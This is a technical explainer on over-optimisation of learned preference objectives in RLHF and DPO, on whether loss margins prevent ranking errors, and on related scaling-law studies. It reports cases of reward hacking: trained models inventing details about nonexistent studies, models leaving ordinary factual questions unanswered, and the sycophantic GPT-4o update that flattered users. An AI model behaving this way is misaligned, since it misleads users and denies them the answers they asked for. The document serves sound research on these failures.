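# Over-optimisation of learned preference objectives, and whether margins prevent ranking errors

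## How models are trained on preferences, and what a ranking error is

Preference learning is the stage of training in which a language model learns from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers. Developers collect comparisons because most people find it far easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Two methods recur throughout the research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

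Both methods use a proxy reward, a signal learned from a limited number of comparisons, in place of the gold reward, which is what people want. The gold reward can't be measured directly, so experimenters usually use a larger reward model to stand in for it, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises but the gold reward falls. Both methods also use a smooth loss function in place of the ranking error, which is the share of pairs that the model's scores put in the wrong order. Researchers disagree about whether that loss must also include a margin, a minimum lead for the preferred answer, and stating the disagreement takes a little mathematics.

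### One pair, and a model of the person who judged it

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as preferred. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. Answer A is "seven minutes for a soft yolk, eleven for a hard one", and answer B is "it depends how you like it". A rater picks A. The pair records only that choice, not how strongly the rater preferred A or how many other people would have picked B. Most datasets give only a single rater's choice or the majority's, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024).

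To get from choices to numbers, RLHF and DPO usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every answer y has a hidden reward r(y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal rewards, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt does not change these probabilities, so comparisons cannot reveal an answer's absolute reward. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the model makes two assumptions that real preferences violate: that only reward differences matter, and that preferences are transitive,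 so an answer that beats B will probably also beat any answer that B beats.

To fit a reward model under this assumption, developers take the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), averaged over the pairs.

### Reward minus a penalty

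The second half of RLHF trains the language model against the fitted reward. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y) for the probability under the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training. The objective to maximise is

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model in training, π, has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y written by π, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the divergence from drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward, which comes to about 6 at n = 1,000. The number β sets how heavily each unit of divergence is penalised, so a smaller β lets the model move further.

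The penalty keeps the model's answers similar to those the reward model learned from, which were written by the reference model or a similar model. The reward model's scores are less reliable on very different answers. The penalty also keeps the model from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

A simplified example shows the trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the reference model. Suppose, unrealistically, that A and B are the only possible answers to the egg question, that the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, that their rewards are 1 and 0, and that β is 1. A model that keeps the reference probabilities has an expected reward of 0.2 and no penalty. A model that always answers A has a reward of 1 but a penalty of log 5, about 1.61, so its net score is below zero. The best net score, just under 0.30, comes from giving A a probability of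 0.405, which yields an expected reward of 0.405 and a penalty of 0.109. Halving β raises the best probability for A to 0.65, and at β = 0.1 it exceeds 0.999.

Nobody can compute the best compromise directly for a real language model, and ordinary gradient methods do not apply to the objective as it stands because text consists of discrete tokens. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, typically an algorithm called PPO. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm uses the scores to update the language model.

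### DPO in four steps

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to pursue the same objective without the reward model or reinforcement learning. The argument below holds the prompt fixed.

1. For any reward r, the best model has a closed form: πᵣ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why πᵣ is best, substitute it into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ πᵣ). Training cannot alter Z, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals πᵣ. In the egg case the two weights are 0.544 and 0.8, Z is 1.344, and division gives the 0.405 found above.

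2. Solve that equation for the reward: r(y) = β log(πᵣ(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. The reward now appears in terms of the model's own probabilities, apart from Z, which nobody can compute for a real model because the sum runs over every possible text.

3. Take the difference between two answers. Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels, and r(A) − r(B) = β log(πᵣ(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(πᵣ(B)/π₀(B)). For the egg this is 0.705 + 0.295 = 1, the reward difference we started with.

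4. Put the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, replace πᵣ with the model in training, and take the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice. The result is the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ(u), where u = β log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(other)/π₀(other))

The score gap u is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score. The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and, in step 1, that π can be any distribution, although no actual network can represent every distribution. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out a further weakness in practice, which is that RLHF and DPO both treat the estimated reward as if it were exact, however few comparisons it is based on.

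At the start of training the model and the reference model are the same, so every score gap u (which includes β) is 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. A pair at u = 2 has a loss of 0.13, and a pair at u = −2 has a loss of 2.13. Each pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−u), which is 0.88 at u = −2, 0.50 at 0 and 0.12 at 2, so badly misordered pairs get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the loss without this weight could make the language model degenerate. The weight never reaches zero, so training keeps widening gaps that already have the right sign.

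How far the model must move from the reference model to reach a gap of 2 depends heavily on β. The default in the original DPO code is 0.1, with 0.5 for summarisation. At 0.1, a gap of 2 means the odds of the preferred answer against the other have grown by a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million, relative to the reference model. Such a large change is plausible because the probability of a whole answer is a product over hundreds of tokens, but it shows how weakly a small β constrains the model.

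### Ranking error, surrogates and margins

Even when the aim is to put pairs in the right order, the ranking error is hard to minimise directly with gradient descent, the standard way of training a network. For a single pair, the error is a 0-1 loss: 1 for the wrong order and 0 for the right one. Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, but this loss is flat except for a jump at a score gap of zero, where the slope is undefined. Moving a score gap from −2 to −0.1, for example, leaves the loss at 1. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore treat direct minimisation as intractable and describe the losses in use as surrogates.

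A surrogate loss is a continuous function Φ(u) of the score gap u that training minimises in place of the ranking error. DPO uses the logistic loss, Φ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)), which equals −log σ(u). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) places DPO in a family of algorithms that differ only in Φ. IPO uses (u − 1)² and SLiC uses max(0, 1 − u). Both have a target gap of 1, but only IPO penalises a larger gap. A gap of 3 gives a loss of 4 under IPO and 0 under SLiC.

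On a single pair, a logistic loss below 0.69 means the order is right, and a loss above 0.69 means it is wrong. The average loss over many pairs is a less reliable guide to ranking error. If nine pairs have a gap of 2 and a tenth has a gap of −2, the average loss is 0.33 and the ranking error is 10%. If all ten pairs have a gap of 0.5, the average loss is higher, at 0.47, even though there are no ranking errors.

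Zero is also not always the right baseline for a loss. If 73% of people prefer A to B, no score gap can agree with everyone's preference. The lowest average logistic loss is then 0.58, at a gap of 1, and the lowest ranking error is 27%. Theorists therefore study the excess loss, which is the loss minus the lowest attainable loss. The lowest attainable loss can be taken over all functions or only over the model's own class, and this choice can lead to different conclusions about the same loss.

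With a margin γ, training minimises Φ(u − γ) instead of Φ(u), which shifts the surrogate curve to the right by γ. The table gives the logistic loss with and without a margin of 1.

| Score gap u | Order of the pair | No margin: Φ(u) | Margin of 1: Φ(u − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | wrong | 2.13 | 3.05 |
| −1 | wrong | 1.31 | 2.13 |
| 0 | tie | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| 1 | right | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 2 | right | 0.13 | 0.31 |
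| 3 | right | 0.05 | 0.13 |

With the margin, a pair that leads by 1 has the same loss and receives the same push as a tie did before. The second column is unchanged because the margin alters what training works on, not the definition of an error. The margin is also a soft constraint, so a pair that falls short of it has a higher loss but can still occur.

The table includes β in the score gap, whereas Mohri and Zhong put β inside Φ, defining the logistic loss as log(1 + e^(−βu)). A margin of γ on their scale therefore corresponds to βγ in the table. For example, at β = 0.1, their margin of 10 corresponds to a margin of 1 in the table.

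### Two meanings of "ranks higher"

DPO scores an answer by dividing its probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by β. The claim that a model ranks A above B can therefore mean either that A has the higher DPO score or that the model gives A the higher probability.

Contextual preference accuracy is how often the preferred answer's probability, relative to the other answer's, is higher under the trained model than under the reference model. The term comes from *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026). It measures how often u has the right sign, so for DPO's own scores it equals 1 minus the ranking error, ties aside. Likelihood ranking accuracy is how often the trained model gives the preferred answer the higher probability, without comparison to a reference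 model. Chen and colleagues use this measure, which they call ranking accuracy, because users receive answers drawn from the model's probabilities, not from its probability ratios. Longer texts have lower probabilities and preferred answers tend to be longer, so Chen and colleagues also report a version that normalises for length, though they warn that nobody knows how to sample from the normalised probabilities.

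The papers also treat ties differently. Wills and colleagues give a tie half credit, Chen and colleagues count it as correct, and Mohri and Zhong award it to whichever answer comes first in the pair. The choice matters because the theory involves a model that gives every answer the same score, and such a model ties on every pair.

The two measures can give different results. In the egg case at β = 1, the best model raises A's probability from 0.2 to 0.405, which counts as a success under contextual preference accuracy. B is still more likely, at 0.595, which counts as a failure under likelihood ranking accuracy. The sign of the score and the order of the likelihoods are therefore not equivalent for DPO, although *AMaPO* (2025), which proposes an adaptive margin, treats them as equivalent for the vast majority of DPO-style methods.

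Both measures use only answers already in a dataset, so they don't measure how good the model's own answers are. Researchers measure that with the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a human or machine judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. The win rate is closer to what developers care about, but it costs more to measure.

### The dispute

Researchers disagree about what goes wrong when models are trained on preferences, and there are three main views. The first is that any signal learned from limited comparisons will fail if training optimises it too hard. Gao and colleagues hold this view for reward models, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) for DPO and its relatives, and most recently Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Barla and colleagues agree, and their remedy shifts the sigmoid in the opposite direction to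 a margin. Mohri and Zhong instead blame the loss, arguing that for classes of models such as neural networks, a low logistic loss guarantees nothing about ranking error unless training enforces a margin. Wills and colleagues hold that the loss is sound, because the function that minimises it also maximises contextual preference accuracy. They attribute errors to preferences that the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent, models of limited capacity and too little data.

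## The view that any learned preference signal fails when optimised too hard

According to the oldest of the three views, the problem comes from optimising an estimate. The estimated reward is the true reward plus an error. Training raises the probability of answers with a high estimated reward, whether they are good or their errors happen to be large and positive. Mild optimisation mostly finds good answers because it stays among common answers, and raters have compared many like them. Harder optimisation reaches rarer answers, where few comparisons constrain the estimate and large errors are more likely. Past some point, further optimisation increases the error more than the true reward.

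This argument applies whatever the loss. The logistic loss, a loss with a margin and IPO's squared loss all produce an estimate from a finite number of comparisons, and that estimate will be wrong somewhere. A better loss, a larger network or more data may shrink the errors and delay the point where further optimisation makes outputs worse, but on this view none of them prevents the decline. The claim is almost impossible to refute in this general form, because the decline could always start with more optimisation than anyone has tried. The practical question is whether it starts within the range of ordinary training.

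### A rare answer with a wrong score

A reward model that ranks answers almost perfectly can still push training towards a bad answer, as an invented example shows. A prompt has three possible answers. A and B each have a probability of 0.495 under the reference model, and C has a probability of 0.01. The true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and −2. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 4.

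Suppose we test this reward model on pairs of different answers drawn from the reference model. About 96% of the pairs consist of A and B, which it orders correctly, so its ranking error is only about 4%. If we then train a language model against it, the closed form from step 1 of the DPO derivation, with the estimated reward as r, gives the best model for each β.

| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | KL | Estimated reward | True reward |
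|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (no training) | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.535 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 0.539 | 0.441 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.618 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.689 | 0.503 |
| 2 | 0.589 | 0.357 | 0.053 | 0.076 | 0.803 | 0.483 |
| 1 | 0.564 | 0.207 | 0.229 | 0.609 | 1.479 | 0.106 |

The estimated reward rises all the way down the table, while the true reward peaks near β = 3. Up to that point, A's probability rises by about 0.07, which adds 0.07 to the true reward, and C's rises by 0.021, which subtracts 0.042. Between β = 2 and β = 1, C's probability rises by 0.175, which lowers the true reward by 0.35, and A's probability also falls. As β approaches zero, nearly every answer is C, the estimated reward approaches 4 and the true reward approaches −2.

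Using a margin to force a wider score gap between A and B would not reliably put A above C, because comparing A with B constrains only the difference between their scores. A gap of 10 could come from raising A's score to 10, which would happen to put A above C, or from lowering B's score to −9, which would leave C three points above A. A loss computed on A–B pairs has the same value in both cases, so it does not favour the first. In the second case, the true reward at β = 1 is 0.134, hardly better than 0.106 and far below the untrained model's 0.475.

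The example lacks data on C. Only comparisons that include C carry information about it, and these make up 4% of the pairs, so a sample of 20 pairs has a 45% chance of containing none. With enough of these comparisons, the mistake would show up in the ordinary logistic loss. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model's average loss over all pairs is 0.685, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives every answer the same score and 0.570 for the true rewards.

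### The rise and fall with a reward model

The example shows that over-optimisation can happen, but it uses a hand-picked score for C. Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in real networks. Their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. They set aside 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They set the KL penalty to zero in most of the PPO runs.

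With both methods the gold reward rose and then fell. Two formulas describe its gain over the starting model, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constant a sets how steeply the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how soon it turns down. (These are α and β in the paper, but β already has another meaning here.) For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the reward peaks at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). A caption in the paper labels a/(2b) as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The gain falls back to zero at d = a/b, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and its height is b times that distance.

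Larger proxy reward models have a smaller b, and in the reinforcement learning runs a single value of a fits all sizes. The gold reward therefore peaks later and higher with larger proxies. With a = 1, for instance, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the reinforcement learning peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. The size of the language model mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, since it performed better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

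Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had seen data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10, and the formula predicted the result well. This test deserves special weight because curves like these are easy to fit after the fact.

One of their prompts, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows what over-optimised answers can look like with a 12-million-parameter proxy. The best of 10 answers by proxy reward is "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 is a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, however. The best of 30,000 is an answer about potholes with a gold reward of 0.55, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

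Random error alone would make the gold reward rise more slowly, but would not make it fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold reward, or half a point if the two variances are equal. For the gold reward to fall, the errors must get worse in the direction in which optimisation moves. Gao and colleagues think the most likely cause of most of the fall is answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, but they did not test this separately. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Answer C in the table is an extreme case of this.

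The KL penalty, the obvious precaution against over-optimisation, worked like early stopping in these experiments. It made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL, without raising the curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### The same curve without a reward model

The usual explanations for over-optimisation in RLHF are the separate reward model and the scoring of newly written answers during training. DPO has neither, so it might be expected to avoid the problem. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, using about 92,000 preference pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the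 dataset, and the researchers used the win rate in place of the gold reward.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. At small values of β, most runs of the largest model reached their best win rate after a quarter of one pass through the data, then declined while KL kept growing. This decline began before training had used any pair twice, so repetition of the same pairs cannot have caused it. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning described the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in the square root of KL did about as well, so we cannot identify a single best formula from these data. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the overall rise and fall is more reliable than the details of any one curve. The same trend appeared for DPO and SLiC with a different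 model, Gemma 2, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

Rafailov and colleagues also compared each trained model's win rate with how accurately its DPO-style scores ordered preference pairs. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak correlation, but it came entirely from larger models doing better on both measures and disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss did not predict win rate any better. If this holds generally, it weakens the case for any remedy that works only by lowering ranking error on pairs from a dataset, because a model can order those pairs well and still write poor answers.

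They attribute this to the loss leaving too much undetermined. Take a prompt with three answers and a dataset with two contradictory votes, one for the first answer over the second and one for the reverse. If the reference model gives those two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model also does. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 satisfy this, and so do 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. The third answer appears in no pair, so its probability affects the loss only through the other two. A consistent preference with a large gap would not help, because at β = 1 a gap of 3 makes the first answer about 20 times as likely as the second but still allows 90% of the probability to lie on the third.

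To test whether training actually moves probability to such answers, they trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two short sequences of choices. DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted a substantial share of the probability to sequences that were not in the data, although the results for DPO varied a lot between runs. One pair is a deliberately harsh test, and the loss surface for 92,000 pairs may behave differently, though even that many pairs cover only a tiny fraction of all possible texts.

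IPO did better than DPO and SLiC. It kept the KL lower at the same β, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues connect this to IPO's fixed margin, but SLiC shares IPO's target gap and over-optimised about as much as DPO. Since only IPO penalises gaps above the target, that penalty is a likelier cause of its better results than the requirement to reach the target. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a correction for answer length, the best-known flaw of preference data, and the win rate still rose and then fell.

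### How much optimisation the data can support

If errors come from too few comparisons, the safe amount of optimisation should grow with the data. In earlier work, Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, and that above that threshold more data gave better gold rewards. Repeating the same comparisons helped very little. Four passes over 2,000 pairs left the validation loss at 0.684, almost the same as after one pass, while one pass over 8,000 pairs lowered it to 0.655. They found no simple formula for the effect of data.

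Aouad and colleagues propose one, derived from a simple problem of selection. There is a large stock of possible answers, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. A dataset records M comparisons between pairs of answers, and whoever chose the pairs knew nothing about the rewards. The reference model picks among the suitable answers without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. The trained model can use the comparisons in any way at all, provided its KL divergence from the reference model is at most K. Its average gain over μ then obeys

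gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The formula contains two upper bounds on the gain, the first of which comes from the divergence. For any positive number t, a standard inequality bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2. Setting t = √(2K)/σ makes the two terms equal and gives σ√(2K), which matches the initial rise, proportional to √KL, that Gao and colleagues observed.

The amount of data sets a second ceiling on the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The labels give no information about any other answer, so its expected reward remains μ. All the gain must therefore come from compared answers that also suit the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of those. The best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Extending this argument to let N vary gives a ceiling of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

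The second ceiling rises slowly as the dataset grows. For example, with σ = 1 and p = 0.01, a dataset of 3,000 comparisons limits the gain to 2.87, which the first ceiling reaches at K = 4.1. With a hundred times as many comparisons (300,000), the limit rises by 45% to 4.17, which the first ceiling reaches at K = 8.7.

To show that the bound can nearly be reached, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that compares every pair among roughly √(2M) answers. They prove that a model trained on it achieves a gain of the same form, with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). For large datasets and budgets, the two gains differ by a factor of at most about √2. The gain still grows in the same way if raters make random errors as the Bradley–Terry model describes.

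In practice, K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K misses some of the possible gain, and a larger K cannot add to it and risks over-optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the KL is close to log n − 1, so n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The theorem limits the gain in gold reward, but it does not imply that the reward will eventually fall. In the construction that nearly attains the limit, the proxy reward of an answer is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. The average gold reward therefore equals the average proxy reward for every model that uses the data, so extra optimisation never hurts on average and the gain levels off. C's score of 4 in the earlier example was not an expectation of this kind, which would have stayed near the average because of the missing comparisons. The gold reward falls only if the proxy is overconfident where data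 are thin, a weakness that pessimistic methods try to correct.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds a similar trade-off with a different analysis. It studies both ordinary best-of-n and a softer version that samples from the n answers, giving higher probability to those with higher proxy rewards. If the proxy has no error, the bound is best with the strongest possible selection. If the proxy has some error, stronger selection improves one term of the bound and worsens another, and an intermediate strength is best for a given n.

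To test their formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, about twelve times the size of the one in the 2022 experiments. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt and 300,000 in all. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n at many values of n, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached.

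For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain across ten dataset sizes. A line in log M explained 99.0%, a line in √M 80.3%, and a line in M 57.1%. Replacing best-of-n with a reweighting of the stored answers that imitates KL-penalised reinforcement learning hardly changed the results. With labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones, √(log M) still explained 95% to 96% of the variation.

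These figures give strong evidence that the gain grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, and they rule out growth as fast as √M over this range. The evidence that the gain follows √(log M) rather than log M is weaker. √(log M) fits significantly better for the two larger proxies with clean labels. For the smallest proxy the two fits are statistically indistinguishable, and log M fits slightly better when that proxy learns from noisy labels.

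The advice about K is less well supported than the formula for the gain, because the reported fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. Nobody has measured p for real prompts, so the theory gives the rate at which K should grow but not its value. The experiments added comparisons by adding prompts, so the amount of data and its variety increased together. Gold rewards on the four prompts inspected were not normally distributed, which makes the good fit more impressive but leaves it partly unexplained. The study used no human raters and did not train a language model against the proxies.

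### A fall or a plateau

A more recent experiment did train language models, and its results are milder than those of 2022. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning against proxies of similar size, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold reward. They put proxy and gold rewards on a common scale and calculated the share of the proxy gain that had no matching gold gain. After 600 training steps, that share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the language model and proxy.

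The gold reward, however, mostly levelled off rather than fell. In one run it peaked at step 370 and then stayed level, while the share of proxy gain without a matching gold gain grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end. The drop from the peak never exceeded 0.10 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty, set at β = 0.005. In exploratory runs the drop was 0.067 with a looser penalty of 0.001 and at most 0.007 with penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. The two sets of results are compatible, since Gao and colleagues had mostly trained without a penalty. But if over-optimisation requires the gold reward to fall, most of the 2026 runs barely show it.

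Behaviour can change greatly even when the average stays level. All the proxies learned from the same pool of preference pairs, yet the Qwen proxy favoured confident detail and the Llama proxy favoured a show of diligence. When asked about studies, laws or companies that do not exist, models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Models trained against the Llama proxy did so in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. Proxies learned from the same kind of data thus had different errors, and training amplified the errors of whichever proxy it used.

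More training data reduced the problem, as Aouad and colleagues would predict. When Wang and colleagues selected the best of 64 answers using proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 42% of the gain in proxy score came without a gain in gold score. That share fell to 25% with 20,000 pairs and 17% with 80,000.

The KL value at which over-optimisation begins varies between training methods and between models, so a developer cannot assume that a limit that is safe for one model will be safe for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studied a variant of RLHF that rewards varied output and has no reference model in its objective. In that study, Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without an immediate collapse, while the 2.8-billion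 model over-optimised severely at similar KL values.

Theory also does not guarantee that the true reward rises and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the average true reward in best-of-n sampling has at most one turning point as optimisation increases, whether measured by n or by KL. That point can be a peak, but it can also be a trough, where the true reward falls and then recovers.

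### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Deployed cases are harder to interpret because there is no gold reward to plot. The best documented case is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

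According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

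Offline evaluations before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

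Experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this account. Neither of their proxies gave clearly higher rewards to answers that adopted a user's mistaken suggestion, and reinforcement learning did not make such answers more common. They suspect sycophancy would grow under a reward model that favours agreement. OpenAI says user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The episode supports the broad claim that learned signals fail under optimisation, but it is weak evidence that quality first rises and then falls as optimisation increases. OpenAI changed the mixture of signals and published no measurements of quality at different strengths of optimisation. Its diagnosis was also early and came from the company responsible. Users in the A/B test apparently preferred the new model, so the problem was a mismatch between what people approve of in the moment and what serves them well. Gao and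 colleagues had identified this mismatch as a further source of over-optimisation but left it out of their experiments, because their gold reward model represented raters' labels rather than the intentions behind them. A different loss would not correct the mismatch, since even a reward model that predicted every thumbs-up perfectly would favour flattery wherever users did.

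## The view that the standard loss gives no guarantee without a margin

In a paper for ICML 2026, Mohri and Zhong argue that without a margin, a neural network that comes close to the lowest possible logistic loss need not come close to the lowest possible ranking error. Their argument covers ordinary reward models as well as DPO. It assumes there is a correct order to learn, and it does not depend on a shortage of comparisons. Earlier researchers had reached a more favourable conclusion about the logistic loss, but under an assumption that Mohri and Zhong reject.

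### Consistency when any function is allowed

A surrogate loss is consistent if driving its excess to zero also drives the excess ranking error to zero. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when this holds for binary classification. Preference pairs fit their setting if the two classes are "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better", and the score gap is the classifier's output.

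Their condition, classification calibration, concerns one input at a time. In the earlier case where 73% of people prefer A to B, the lowest average logistic loss is 0.58. Among gaps that fail to put A first, the lowest is 0.69, at a gap of zero. Getting this pair wrong therefore gives an excess loss of at least 0.11. A loss is classification-calibrated if the excess loss from a wrong order has a positive minimum for every split of opinion except exactly 50%.

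Bartlett and colleagues show that a convex loss meets the condition exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at a gap of zero. The logistic loss does, with a slope of −1/2, as do the hinge loss max(0, 1 − u) and the exponential loss e^(−u). A loss with a kink at zero can fail even if it decreases everywhere. One of their examples equals e^(−2u) for gaps up to zero and e^(−u) for positive gaps. If 40% of people prefer A, this loss is lowest at a tie, so minimising it does not rank B first.

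Calibration implies an inequality that holds for every function and every distribution of data. For the logistic loss, the excess ranking error is at most √(2 × excess loss), so a function within 0.02 of the lowest attainable loss has a ranking error at most 20 percentage points above the minimum. Bartlett and colleagues leave out errors due to a finite sample or a limited class of functions to isolate the effect of the surrogate. They take the lowest attainable loss over all measurable functions, which in practice means any function.

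### Three or more answers

Ranking is harder than classification because scores link the pairs. If X scores 2 points above Y and Y scores 1 point above Z, X must score 3 points above Z. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, proved that this link makes every convex loss on score gaps inconsistent, even when the data are fairly clean and any scoring function is allowed.

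One of their proofs gives an example with three answers, X, Y and Z. Of all the votes, 25% put X above Y, 1% put Y above Z, 50% put X above Z, and 24% put Z above X. The order X, Y, Z contradicts only 24% of the votes, the fewest possible. Yet the logistic loss is lowest when X scores 0, Z scores −0.79 and Y scores −3.26, which puts Z above Y although every vote between them went to Y. This happens because Y lost every comparison with X, while Z won about a third of its comparisons with X, and the votes between Y and Z are too few to outweigh that difference.

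A margin does not help here. With a margin of 1, the loss is lowest when X scores 0, Z scores −1.33 and Y scores −4.20, so Z still ranks above Y. Duchi and colleagues prove that margin losses are inconsistent in general, even when stronger preferences get larger margins. They also prove that finding the best order for arbitrary votes is NP-hard, so a loss that is both easy to minimise and always consistent is unlikely to exist.

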